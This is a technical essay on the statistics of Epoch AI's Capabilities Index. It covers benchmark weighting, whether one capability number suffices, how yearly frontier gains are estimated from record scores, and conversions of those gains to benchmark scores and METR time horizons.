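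Testing random subsets of benchmarks doesn't measure progress on tasks that no benchmark covers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work. If models are improving more slowly at long, untidy jobs with no clear right answer, no random subset will show it.

A more demanding check would remove all the benchmarks on one subject at a time, refit all the difficulties and slopes, and see how the trend changed. Ho and colleagues made one deliberate split, between benchmarks that developers advertise and those they don't, but both groups covered a mix of subjects.

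### Ways to change the weights

Using results on individual questions would solve the splitting problem but would exclude the many benchmarks that publish only averages. It would also create a new imbalance, because MMLU would contribute more than 500 times as many results as a 30-question test. This would matter less for the latest models, because they answer most MMLU questions correctly and those answers carry little information. For models in the middle of MMLU's range, MMLU could outweigh all the other benchmarks. Epoch would need to account for correlations between results on questions from the same benchmark.

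A simpler option is to choose a smaller, more balanced set of benchmarks, perhaps with one or two tests for each skill. Ho and colleagues suggest curated sets for users who find some benchmarks more reliable or relevant than others. But using fewer benchmarks would make the estimates less precise. Models in the paper's data have only about seven scores each on average, so dropping half the benchmarks would leave many models below the minimum of four and remove some of the links between old and new tests.

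After the launch, a commenter asked how the index would be adapted as its benchmarks saturated, and Epoch AI replied that it planned to let users define their own subset. It has since released a tool that shows the mathematics and software engineering scores and lets readers who disagree with its selection design their own variant. The tool is useful for comparing models released at about the same time. But if custom variants keep the difficulties and slopes of the general fit, as the ready-made ones do, they can't show how the choice of subjects affects the long-run trend.

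Ho and colleagues also suggest that users could keep all the benchmarks and assign weights to them. In the least-squares version, this means multiplying each squared error by a chosen number before adding them up. These weights would apply in addition to the ones that the fit creates. For WeirdML to count as much as ARC-AGI, its squared errors would need a weight of about 7 for a model at 145, but about 0.4 for a model at 160. No fixed set of weights can therefore give two such benchmarks equal influence along the whole scale.

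There is also no obvious source for the right weights. Statisticians weight consumer price indices by what households spend on food, rent and transport, but there is no equivalent for general capability. Weights based on wages would favour different tests from weights based on scientific value or danger, and someone who wanted a particular model to win could look for weights that made it win.

The most direct remedy for families of similar tests is to group them in the fit. The fit could then estimate how much a model's mathematics scores tend to rise or fall together, and count six good ones as less than six independent pieces of evidence. Dividing each test's weight by the number of tests in its group would be easier but too harsh, because it would count the whole group as roughly one test, and the six tests in the earlier calculation were still worth more than two. The first method needs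 an additional estimate for each model in each subject, from data that are already sparse. Someone would also have to choose the groups, and it isn't clear whether WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code, belongs with programming, with scientific reasoning or in a group of its own.

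## Whether one number can describe what a model can do

The formula behind the index gives each model a single capability score, so a model with a higher score should beat one with a lower score on every benchmark, from chess puzzles to software repair. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false. How misleading the index is depends on how far real models depart from the assumption.

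### Models that are better at some subjects than others

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score its capability estimate predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues' fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, where models name the country shown in a picture, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Changing Claude's capability estimate can't fix both errors, because a higher estimate would fit the SWE-bench Verified score better but the GeoBench scores worse.

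The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind trains its models more for tasks involving pictures. They chose these two benchmarks as examples because the fit was poor for them, and among 38 benchmarks a few will probably seem to favour one developer by chance.

Epoch AI's subject scores, which re-estimate a model's capability from its results in one subject, are a more systematic way to look for such differences. Epoch AI calculates a subject score only if the model has results on at least two benchmarks in that subject. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, its mathematics results match what the general fit predicts for a model with a general ECI of 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, the predicted score would be 62% instead of 50%.

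The gap between the two scores understates how specialised a model is, because mathematics results also count towards the general score. Suppose mathematics had a quarter of the weight, and a model performed at 163 on mathematics and 155 on everything else. Its general ECI would be about 157, so the published gap would be six points instead of eight.

The weakness in mathematics that these scores show for Claude models may not last. Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores, while earlier Claude models had larger gaps.

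To calculate its cybersecurity score, Epoch adds extra cybersecurity benchmarks to the whole table and refits it by least squares. It then holds the new difficulties and slopes fixed while it estimates each model's cybersecurity capability. Epoch used an early version of the score, with about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, to check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, which turn software flaws into attacks. Subject scores can reveal a sudden jump like this, but they can't show which subject has improved fastest over several years.

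### The main patterns in the scores

Subject scores only show differences between predefined subjects. Principal component analysis can detect patterns in the scores without predefined groups.

Suppose a hundred pupils sit a maths exam and a physics exam, and their marks have a correlation of 0.8. On a graph with one exam on each axis and both marks on the same scale, the pupils form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. In this example it is the sum of the two marks, and it accounts for 90% of the variation. The second component, at a right angle to the first, is the difference between the two marks and accounts for the remaining 10%.

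With more exams there are more components, each of them a weighted sum of the marks. If every pair of k exams has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025), Greg Burnham applied this analysis to the data behind the index. He used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly even, so a model that ranked high on it did well on nearly every benchmark.

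Burnham then compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape. The second was on the border of statistical significance, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate desktop programs | 0.37 |
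| OSWorld | Operate desktop programs | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict which bucket a falling ball will land in | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham's first impression was that models ranking high on this component are good at long practical tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague looked at the same result and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-ranked models all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest-ranked, including GPT-5, all came from OpenAI.

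The largest positive weights are on benchmarks that test operating computers and doing office work, and don't include the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. This differs slightly from Ho and colleagues' summary of the pattern as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. "Poor vision" is also too broad, since a model often has to read the screen to operate a desktop program.

The method may also have exaggerated the pattern. Burnham filled each gap in the table using the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these would often be other Claude models, so the filled-in scores could make the family look more uniform than it is.

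### How much a second ability would add

Other researchers have found an even stronger general pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) studied 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 79%. The average correlation between those benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula above predicts a share of 81%.

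Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes one analysis of 29 models that found three factors and another in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* cites conflicting results like these as a sign that the available models and tests don't meet the method's requirements.

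A more practical test is whether extra factors improve predictions. Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven, for models left out of the fit. On the four benchmarks closest to paid work, the plain average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors for 81%. Some of this small gain may come from weighting the tests better rather than from measuring extra abilities. The gain appeared only with linear methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

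*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that an 84 × 133 table of models and benchmarks is "effectively rank-2". In other words, two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark reproduce most of the variation. This may sound like evidence for two abilities, but in log-odds Epoch's own formula has two terms:

log-odds of the expected score = slope × capability − slope × difficulty

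A table of log-odds generated by a single capability would therefore also have rank 2, unless someone first subtracted each benchmark's average.

The researchers used the pattern to build BenchPress, a program that predicts missing scores. It is unreliable for a model whose strengths and weaknesses resemble no other model's. A single capability score has the same limitation, so the good average results are least reassuring for an unusual new model.

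### People on the same scale

The assumption of a single capability fits the data much worse when people are included. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' table as if they were models, average people received a higher capability score than experts in their own fields.

Much of this was due to missing data. Most of the average people's results came from tests of common sense, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. They scored 84% on SimpleBench, for example, and three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, the falling-ball test. The lab's "skilled generalists", such as people with doctorates in other subjects, had mostly taken hard science tests and scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. In the fit, average people therefore appeared to have excellent results on hard tests. When the lab added estimates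 for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people.

More data would not solve the whole problem. Suppose an average person scores 100% on VPCT and 25% on GPQA Diamond, while a model scores 40% and 80%. If a single number describes each one's capability, the more capable of the two should score higher on both tests, so no choice of capabilities, difficulties and slopes can reproduce all four scores.

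The same crossing can happen between two AI models, but it is usually much smaller because models tend to score low on the same tests. Epoch AI says its scale reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models on average, not for people. So the index can rank models well but still be a poor guide to how they compare with people.

The lab at first dropped the eight benchmarks that people find easy. This put the groups of people in a sensible order, but only because it left out the tests that didn't fit.

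### Four abilities instead of one

In August 2026, the lab tried a version with four abilities for each model and each group of people. This expression replaces slope × (capability − difficulty) in the S-curve:

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

The θs are the four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights on them, and d sets how hard the benchmark is. All the weights are positive, so more of an ability never lowers the expected score, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all the abilities it draws on at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

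The main version had trouble settling too, since many combinations of abilities and weights fit sparse data equally well. The lab added two assumptions. Experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and a new model is probably better than the previous one in its family. With both in place, all ten runs of the calculation found the same four abilities, although four runs placed the groups of people differently. The last column of this table gives the result from the other six:

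| Ability, as the lab named it | Benchmarks that depend on it most | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
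| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, for lack of recent results |

The lab then compared how well the versions predicted scores left out of the fit, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities each version gave to the true scores. The version with four abilities scored about 1,000 higher than the version with one, with an uncertainty of 33. Most of this gain remained without the two extra assumptions. This is strong evidence that a single capability is not enough to explain the scores in this table. But the table includes people and the tests they find easy, where one number does worst, so the gain for AI models alone is probably smaller.

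It is less clear that these are the right four abilities. "Legacy question answering" may reflect when models took the tests more than what they can do, because the benchmarks that define it best are the eight old ones that no recent model has taken. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* grouped 27 benchmarks by whether the same models did well on them, and got different groups. It put FrontierMath with ARC-AGI instead of with GPQA Diamond, and chess puzzles with software engineering and office work. However, it warns that many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common.

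The shortage of data is also the best practical argument for keeping one number. Estimating four abilities would leave the average model in Ho and colleagues' table with fewer than two scores per ability. The estimates would then depend heavily on extra assumptions like the lab's, while Epoch's index doesn't need to assume which models should be better.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

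High correlations between test scores make one number useful, but they don't show that a single ability causes them. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, for example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age.

Release date could have the same effect as age, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, corrected for this by subtracting from each score the value expected for the model's release date. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests was still positively correlated. A similar correction by Zhu reduced the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for that drop included zero. Release date therefore seems to explain some of the agreement between tests, but not most of it.

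Size is another shared cause, because bigger models tend to do better on most tests. Zhu reports that Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on an older leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer argues that the general pattern has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. If that is right, one number describes recent models less well than older ones. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and recent models score so high on some of these tests that the differences between them may be mostly noise.

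Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the negative average comes mostly from the arithmetic. When all tests have nearly equal weights, as they did here, removing the component makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. With five tests, that alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

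Burnham describes two possible explanations for the general pattern. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities needed for different tasks are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

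He thinks the Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long practical tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improvement in one area carried over easily to others. But he accepts that they might spend this way even if improvement does carry over well.

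The difference between the two explanations matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a model that gains ten ECI points should also get better at tasks such as planning a school timetable, even if nobody trained it to do so. In the contingent world, it might not improve at all. The high correlations between existing tests don't show which explanation is right, because those tests may be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws this conclusion from the single factor it found.

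Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, to see whether its results follow the general component. But outsiders can't tell what would be unusual, because they don't know what developers have trained their models on. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks when the best models do badly on them, which could make models look less general than they are.

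If progress across subjects depends on developers working on each one separately, the index could still rise as quickly as before, but only while they could afford to keep doing so.

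## Measuring how fast the best score rises

The fit doesn't use release dates. Afterwards, Epoch sorts the models by release date and keeps each one that scores higher than every earlier model. The scores of these frontier models are the records. Epoch then plots the records against time and fits a straight line, whose slope is the yearly gain.

### The records

This procedure, called a running maximum, discards most models. In its analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI started with 149 models from four years and ended with 17 records. The table shows a selection of the records since GPT-4, with a column for each edition of the index.

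| Model | Release | December 2025 edition | September 2026 edition | November 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 126.5 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 127.6 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 136.6 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 147.1 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
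| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | – | 155.1 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 161.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | – | 174 |

Most of the September column uses data from September 1, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Astra's score of 167 is from Epoch's page on the model, while Lee gives 166. The two highest scores in the November column are from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That issue came out six days before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has no score for that model.

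The simplest way to get a rate is to compare two records. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days later. The gain was 17 points:

17 / 392 × 365 = 15.8 points a year

The rate is 14.9 points a year with Lee's score of 166 for Astra, and 17.7 with the November score of 169. GPT-5 scores 150 in all three cases, so the rates differ only because Astra's score was revised.

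A line through all the records depends less on any one of them. Epoch uses ordinary least squares, which gives this slope, where t is a model's release date:

slope = sum of (t − average t) × (ECI − average ECI) / sum of (t − average t)²

Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set records, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The formula gives 14.2 points a year for these thirteen, which matches the 14 that Epoch AI published.

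### Why the published rates differ

Epoch and its co-authors have published three main estimates of how fast the frontier as a whole is improving. The first uses the paper's capability units, each worth about 24 ECI points.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Points a year | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 to late 2025 | One line through the records | 13 (0.55 units) | 11 to 16 (95%) |
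| Epoch AI, December 2025 data | April 2024 to December 2025 | Second part of a line with one bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 data | September 2024 to June 2026 | One line through the records | 14 | – |

Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67, and compare a year's gain to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their rate is the lowest of the three estimates because their line includes 2023, when the best score hardly moved after GPT-4, and the other two leave that year out.

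The start date also explains most of the difference between 15.5 and 14. The best score rose by nine points in the five months from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-mini, a pace of about 21 points a year. A line that starts with o1-mini leaves out that rise, so it is less steep than one that starts in April 2024.

The effect is easy to see if the end point and the edition stay the same. These rates all run to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, using the September 2026 edition:

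| First model | Release | Gain | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36.3 | 1,183 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 34.9 | 791 | 16.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 25.8 | 635 | 14.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 19.8 | 539 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 12.5 | 306 | 14.9 |

All five rates are correct, but each measures something slightly different. Someone could get a high rate by starting with GPT-4 Turbo, just before a jump, or a low one by starting with GPT-4. It is safer to choose a start date for a reason unrelated to the scores. Epoch's choice of September 2024 is defensible on that ground because the first reasoning models came out then, though their arrival also moved the scores.

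The published ranges don't all measure the same kind of uncertainty. For the range of 13 to 18, Epoch bootstrapped its list of models, finding the records again and refitting the line each time. This shows how much the rate depends on which models happened to exist, but treats each model's score as exact. For the September 2026 analysis, Epoch instead refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, in which the scores vary.

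### Which models to count

Fitting the trend line only to record scores keeps it from being skewed by the small, cheap models that developers release alongside their best ones. GPT-5 nano, for example, came out on the same day as GPT-5 and scores nine points lower. A line through every model would rise at a different pace, and if developers began to release more small models, the average score would fall even if the best models kept improving at the same rate.

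Five of the thirteen records since September 2024 belong to "Pro" versions of OpenAI models, which cost more to use than the ordinary ones. Without the Pro versions, three more ordinary models become records, and the slope falls from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. The slope falls because the Pro versions' advantage has grown, from 0.3 points for GPT-5 to 3.0 points for GPT-5.5. Including them makes sense for tracking the best available system, but not for tracking how quickly a standard product improves.

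In its April 2026 report on whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to see whether such choices mattered:

- the records, each dated to the model's release;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants;
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records;
- the same daily series, but with a sloping line from each record to the next.

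The second version doesn't select models by their scores, so it can include models that fall short of the record. Epoch's broad conclusions in that report held in all four versions, which is reassuring about the general pattern. The exact rate can still change by a point or so, as it does without the Pro versions.

Mistakes in the underlying table can change the list of records even when the rule is fixed. The December 2025 edition dates Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024 and gives it 132.3, which makes it a record. The September 2026 edition lists two versions of that model, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7, and neither is a record. So the earlier table seems to have combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. If that entry is removed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record instead, and a straight line through the eleven records from April 2024 onwards rises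 by 16.6 points a year rather than 15.9.

GPT-4's score is also uncertain. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts the March 2023 frontier at 122, while Epoch's September figure was 126. Globaia may have mistakenly used the weaker June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores almost exactly 122, or GPT-4's score may have fallen in the latest edition. The average gain up to Claude Fable 5.2 is 14.2 points a year starting from 122 and 13.1 starting from 126.

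### Records set by luck

A running maximum tends to pick lucky scores, just as taking the best of a model's settings does. Suppose ten models all have a true ECI of 150, and their scores have a typical random error of two points, about what Claude Fable 5's 90% interval implies. The highest of the ten scores will average about 153. With only two models, the highest will average about 151.

A constant bias of this kind would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But if the number of close competitors grew from two to ten over two years, the bias would grow by about two points and add roughly one point a year to the measured rate. Larger errors in old scores lower the measured rate, because they inflate the early records more. Some errors are shared. If the index overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark that all the leading models took, their scores rise together and none gains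 an advantage. The net effect on the slope could therefore be positive or negative, and is probably smaller than one point a year.

A record score that is too high by chance can also keep a better model off the list. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, may well be more capable than Claude Fable 5, but it scored 0.9 points lower.

In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) lists direct comparison between models as an advantage of the Bayesian fit. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. So there is more than a one in four chance that Epoch has GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in the wrong order. In principle, Epoch could allow for uncertainty about which model held the record by finding the records separately in each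 draw from the fit and averaging the resulting slopes. The bias would remain, because in each draw some models would set records only because their scores happened to be too high.

Selecting only the records also makes the trend look smoother than it is. The line with one bend has an R² of 0.965 for the 17 records, but records can only go up, and almost any series that only goes up lies fairly close to a rising line. The high R² is therefore weak evidence that the next record will arrive on schedule.

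### How often developers release models

According to Epoch AI, o1 held the lead for a little over three months, the longest any model has led since GPT-4. Models set thirteen records in the 21 months from September 2024, an average of 53 days apart, and seven of those records came in the last nine months of that period. The formula counts each record equally, so months with more records have more influence on the line.

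More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, if the rate is based on the best score available each day. Suppose the best model inside the laboratories always improves by 12 points a year. If developers release a model once a year, the best public model will be six points behind on average. If they release one every month, it will be only half a point behind. If they switch from yearly to monthly releases over the course of a year, the average gap shrinks by 5.5 points, so the average public score rises by 17.5 points in that time instead of 12.

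Epoch's sloping version of the daily series is meant to avoid this effect. Dating each record to its release also largely avoids it, because that method leaves out the flat stretches between records.

A developer reaches a level of capability before it releases a model at that level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a knowledge cutoff of April 2026 but came out in September. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Fable 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. Anthropic also had another internal model by then.

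A constant delay shifts the whole line to the right without changing its slope. But if the delay shrinks from eight months to three over two years, the public sees 29 months of progress in 24 months, and a true pace of 12 points a year looks like 14.5. If the delay grew, for instance because safety testing took longer, progress would look slower. Developers can correct for this with internal versions of the index, but outsiders rarely know when a model finished training.

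### How much one score can move the slope

The records at the ends of a fitted line affect its slope most. For the thirteen records since September 2024, raising o1-mini's score by one point would lower the slope by 0.29 points a year, and raising Claude Fable 5's by one point would increase it by 0.22. Changing the score of GPT-5, which is near the middle, by one point would change the slope by only 0.02.

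This table shows what happens if the scores of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 move to the ends of their 90% intervals (133.0 to 138.0 and 159.3 to 165.8) while all the others stay the same:

| Scores used for the first and last records | Line through all 13 | First and last records only |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| o1-mini at its lowest, Fable 5 at its highest | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| o1-mini at its highest, Fable 5 at its lowest | 13.1 | 12.3 |

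The line is less than half as sensitive as the two-point calculation, but its slope can still change by nearly three points a year. The last two rows show fairly extreme cases, because the two scores are unlikely to be at opposite ends of their intervals at once, but the eleven other scores are uncertain too. An estimate of 14 points a year for this period is therefore compatible with a rate anywhere from about 13 to 16, and a difference of one point a year between two estimates may reflect only uncertainty in the scores.

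The choice of last day can matter even more, especially just after a large jump. In the November 2026 edition, the best score on 8 November was GPT-6 Astra's 169, 19 points above GPT-5's. That is a rise of 15.1 points a year since GPT-5's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the next day, which raised the rate to 19.1 points a year. New records attract attention, so people are most likely to calculate the rate when it is highest.

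Epoch's September 2026 analysis gives a better way to judge a new record. Besides the trend line, it includes a range in which the next frontier model should fall with 90% probability. The range allows for uncertainty in the line and for the usual scatter of records around it. For 12 November 2026, the line is at 168.0 and the range runs from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues note that the score is higher than the earlier trend would have predicted, but that it is "just one data point".

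Part of that gap comes from comparing scores from two editions. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points between Lee's edition and the November one. If Claude Fable 5.2 would also have scored about three points lower on the older scale, its score would be 171, well inside the range. Adding Astra at 166 and Fable 5.2 at 174 to the thirteen records raises the yearly gain from 14.2 to about 15.5 points, but with the adjusted score of 171 for Fable 5.2, the gain rises to only about 14.9.

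### Extending the line

Ho and colleagues also extended their line, which rises 0.55 units a year, to forecast that the best model would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, or roughly 192 on the index. Claude Fable 5.2 already scores 174, so the best score would have to rise only about nine points a year to reach 192 by then. The forecast therefore looks too low so far, although the conversion between the two scales is less certain this far above GPT-5.

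The researchers also tested the approach on past data. They fitted a line to the records up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. They chose that date because it was just before reasoning models appeared, and they wanted to see how the method would do in a bad case. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a record after the cut-off was a reasoning model. A straight line does not account for what drives progress, such as growth in computing power or help from AI systems in research, so it cannot show when one of these is about to change.

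## What a year's gain amounts to

Frontier AI gains about 15 ECI points a year, but a point means nothing outside the index. To picture the gain, we have to convert it into something more familiar, and some conversions are more reliable than others.

### Benchmark scores

On the S-shaped curve, a gain of 15 points multiplies the odds of a benchmark score by the same factor wherever the model starts:

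new odds = old odds × exp(15 × slope)

That factor is about 3.3 on WeirdML, with its slope of 0.08, and about 23 on ARC-AGI, with its slope of 0.21. The change in percentage points depends on the starting score:

| Gain in ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 138 to 153 | 36% to 65% | 17% to 83% |
| 150 to 165 | 59% to 83% | 72% to 98% |
| 174 to 189 | 91% to 97% | Over 99% throughout |

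The last row starts from Claude Fable 5.2's score. From there, another year of progress would barely raise the expected score on either benchmark. But on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty halfway between 174 and 189, the same gain would raise the expected score from 32% to 68%.

Real scores show the same contrast. In an older edition of the index, Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, with scores of 7% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath. xAI's Grok 4, at 145.9, scored 84% and 12%. About a year's progress therefore raised scores by 77 percentage points on one mathematics test and 11 on the other. On the much easier GSM8K, GPT-4 had already scored 92%, so no later model could gain more than eight points.

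The curves are less reliable for a single model. Seven models in that edition have index scores within half a point of 130, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME range from 7% to 29%. Epoch's 90% band around each curve shows only the uncertainty in the expected score, and individual models often fall outside it.

### Steps between known models

A year's gain is about 15 points, or three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is 20 points by definition. It is also about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 144.6 in the September 2026 edition.

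Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That jump is 1.05 of their units, so their average yearly gain of 0.55 units is about half a jump, roughly the step from GPT-4 to o1-mini. They note that this approach is weak because people's impressions of models are vague and depend partly on speed and price, which the index doesn't measure. It is also hard to say what a model two such jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

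Comparisons with other pairs of models can go out of date. Epoch AI once described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but in a 2026 edition of the index, o3 scores 147.3, less than 3 points below GPT-5.

### METR's time horizon

To convert capability into METR's more concrete measure, Ho and colleagues fitted this formula, which gives a model's horizon in minutes from its capability in the paper's units:

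time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The formula gives a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. A year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, whatever the starting point, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives the doubling time as five months, but the same calculation in a footnote gives about four. Doubling every five months would multiply the horizon by only 5.3 a year.

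A gain of fifteen ECI points is about 0.63 units, which would multiply the horizon by ten. Under Epoch AI's rougher rule for the time of the index's launch, that the horizon doubles with every five points, the same gain would multiply it by eight.

The paper also converts its forecast for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that range match the formula only if a week has 168 hours. Seventeen weeks of that length equal about 71 working weeks of 40 hours, or well over a year of one person's work.

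To test the formula, the researchers fitted the line to a random 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons and predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85 on the logarithm of the horizon, which means the typical error was about 39% of the spread in those logarithms. If horizons typically differ from their average by a factor of seven, the predictions would typically be off by a factor of about two.

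Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, so their predictions were worse than always guessing the average horizon. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon, and high correlations are easy to get with so few. The combined score had roughly 26 models, so its own test used only about ten.

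A larger problem is that newer models have both higher capability scores and longer horizons, so the two would correlate even if they measured quite different things. The random split doesn't remove this effect, because the models left out come from the same years as the models used in the fit.

Comparing models released at about the same time is a better test of the index's predictions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 only 73 days apart, and Epoch scored Opus 4.6 5.4 points higher. From that difference, the formula predicts a horizon 2.3 times as long, while the average trend over 73 days predicts one 1.5 times as long. METR measured 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of about 2.5.

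The formula gives close to the right ratio between the two models' horizons, but both horizons are about 40% too short. This comparison also covers only one pair of models, and some agreement on recent models is automatic now that the index includes METR's tasks.

Even a reliable formula would apply only to the kind of tasks METR uses, which are mostly software work. A commenter on Epoch AI's launch post preferred the index because it draws on more varied tests. Converting points into hours makes the scale easier to read, but it can suggest that a model has become ten times better at long tasks of every kind.

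### Levels of human expertise

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got these levels for its groups of people, in the paper's units, after leaving out the eight benchmarks that people find easy. The levels apply only to technical and scientific tests.

| Group | Capability | Some of the scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 35% on MMLU, 80% on TriviaQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 22% on GPQA Diamond, 72% on OSWorld |
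| Domain expert | 2.54 | 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on GeoBench, 90% on MATH |

Frontier AI improves by 0.55 units a year, a little over half the distance from skilled generalist to domain expert. According to the lab, it passed the average human level in late 2022, the generalist level in early 2024 and the expert level in 2025.

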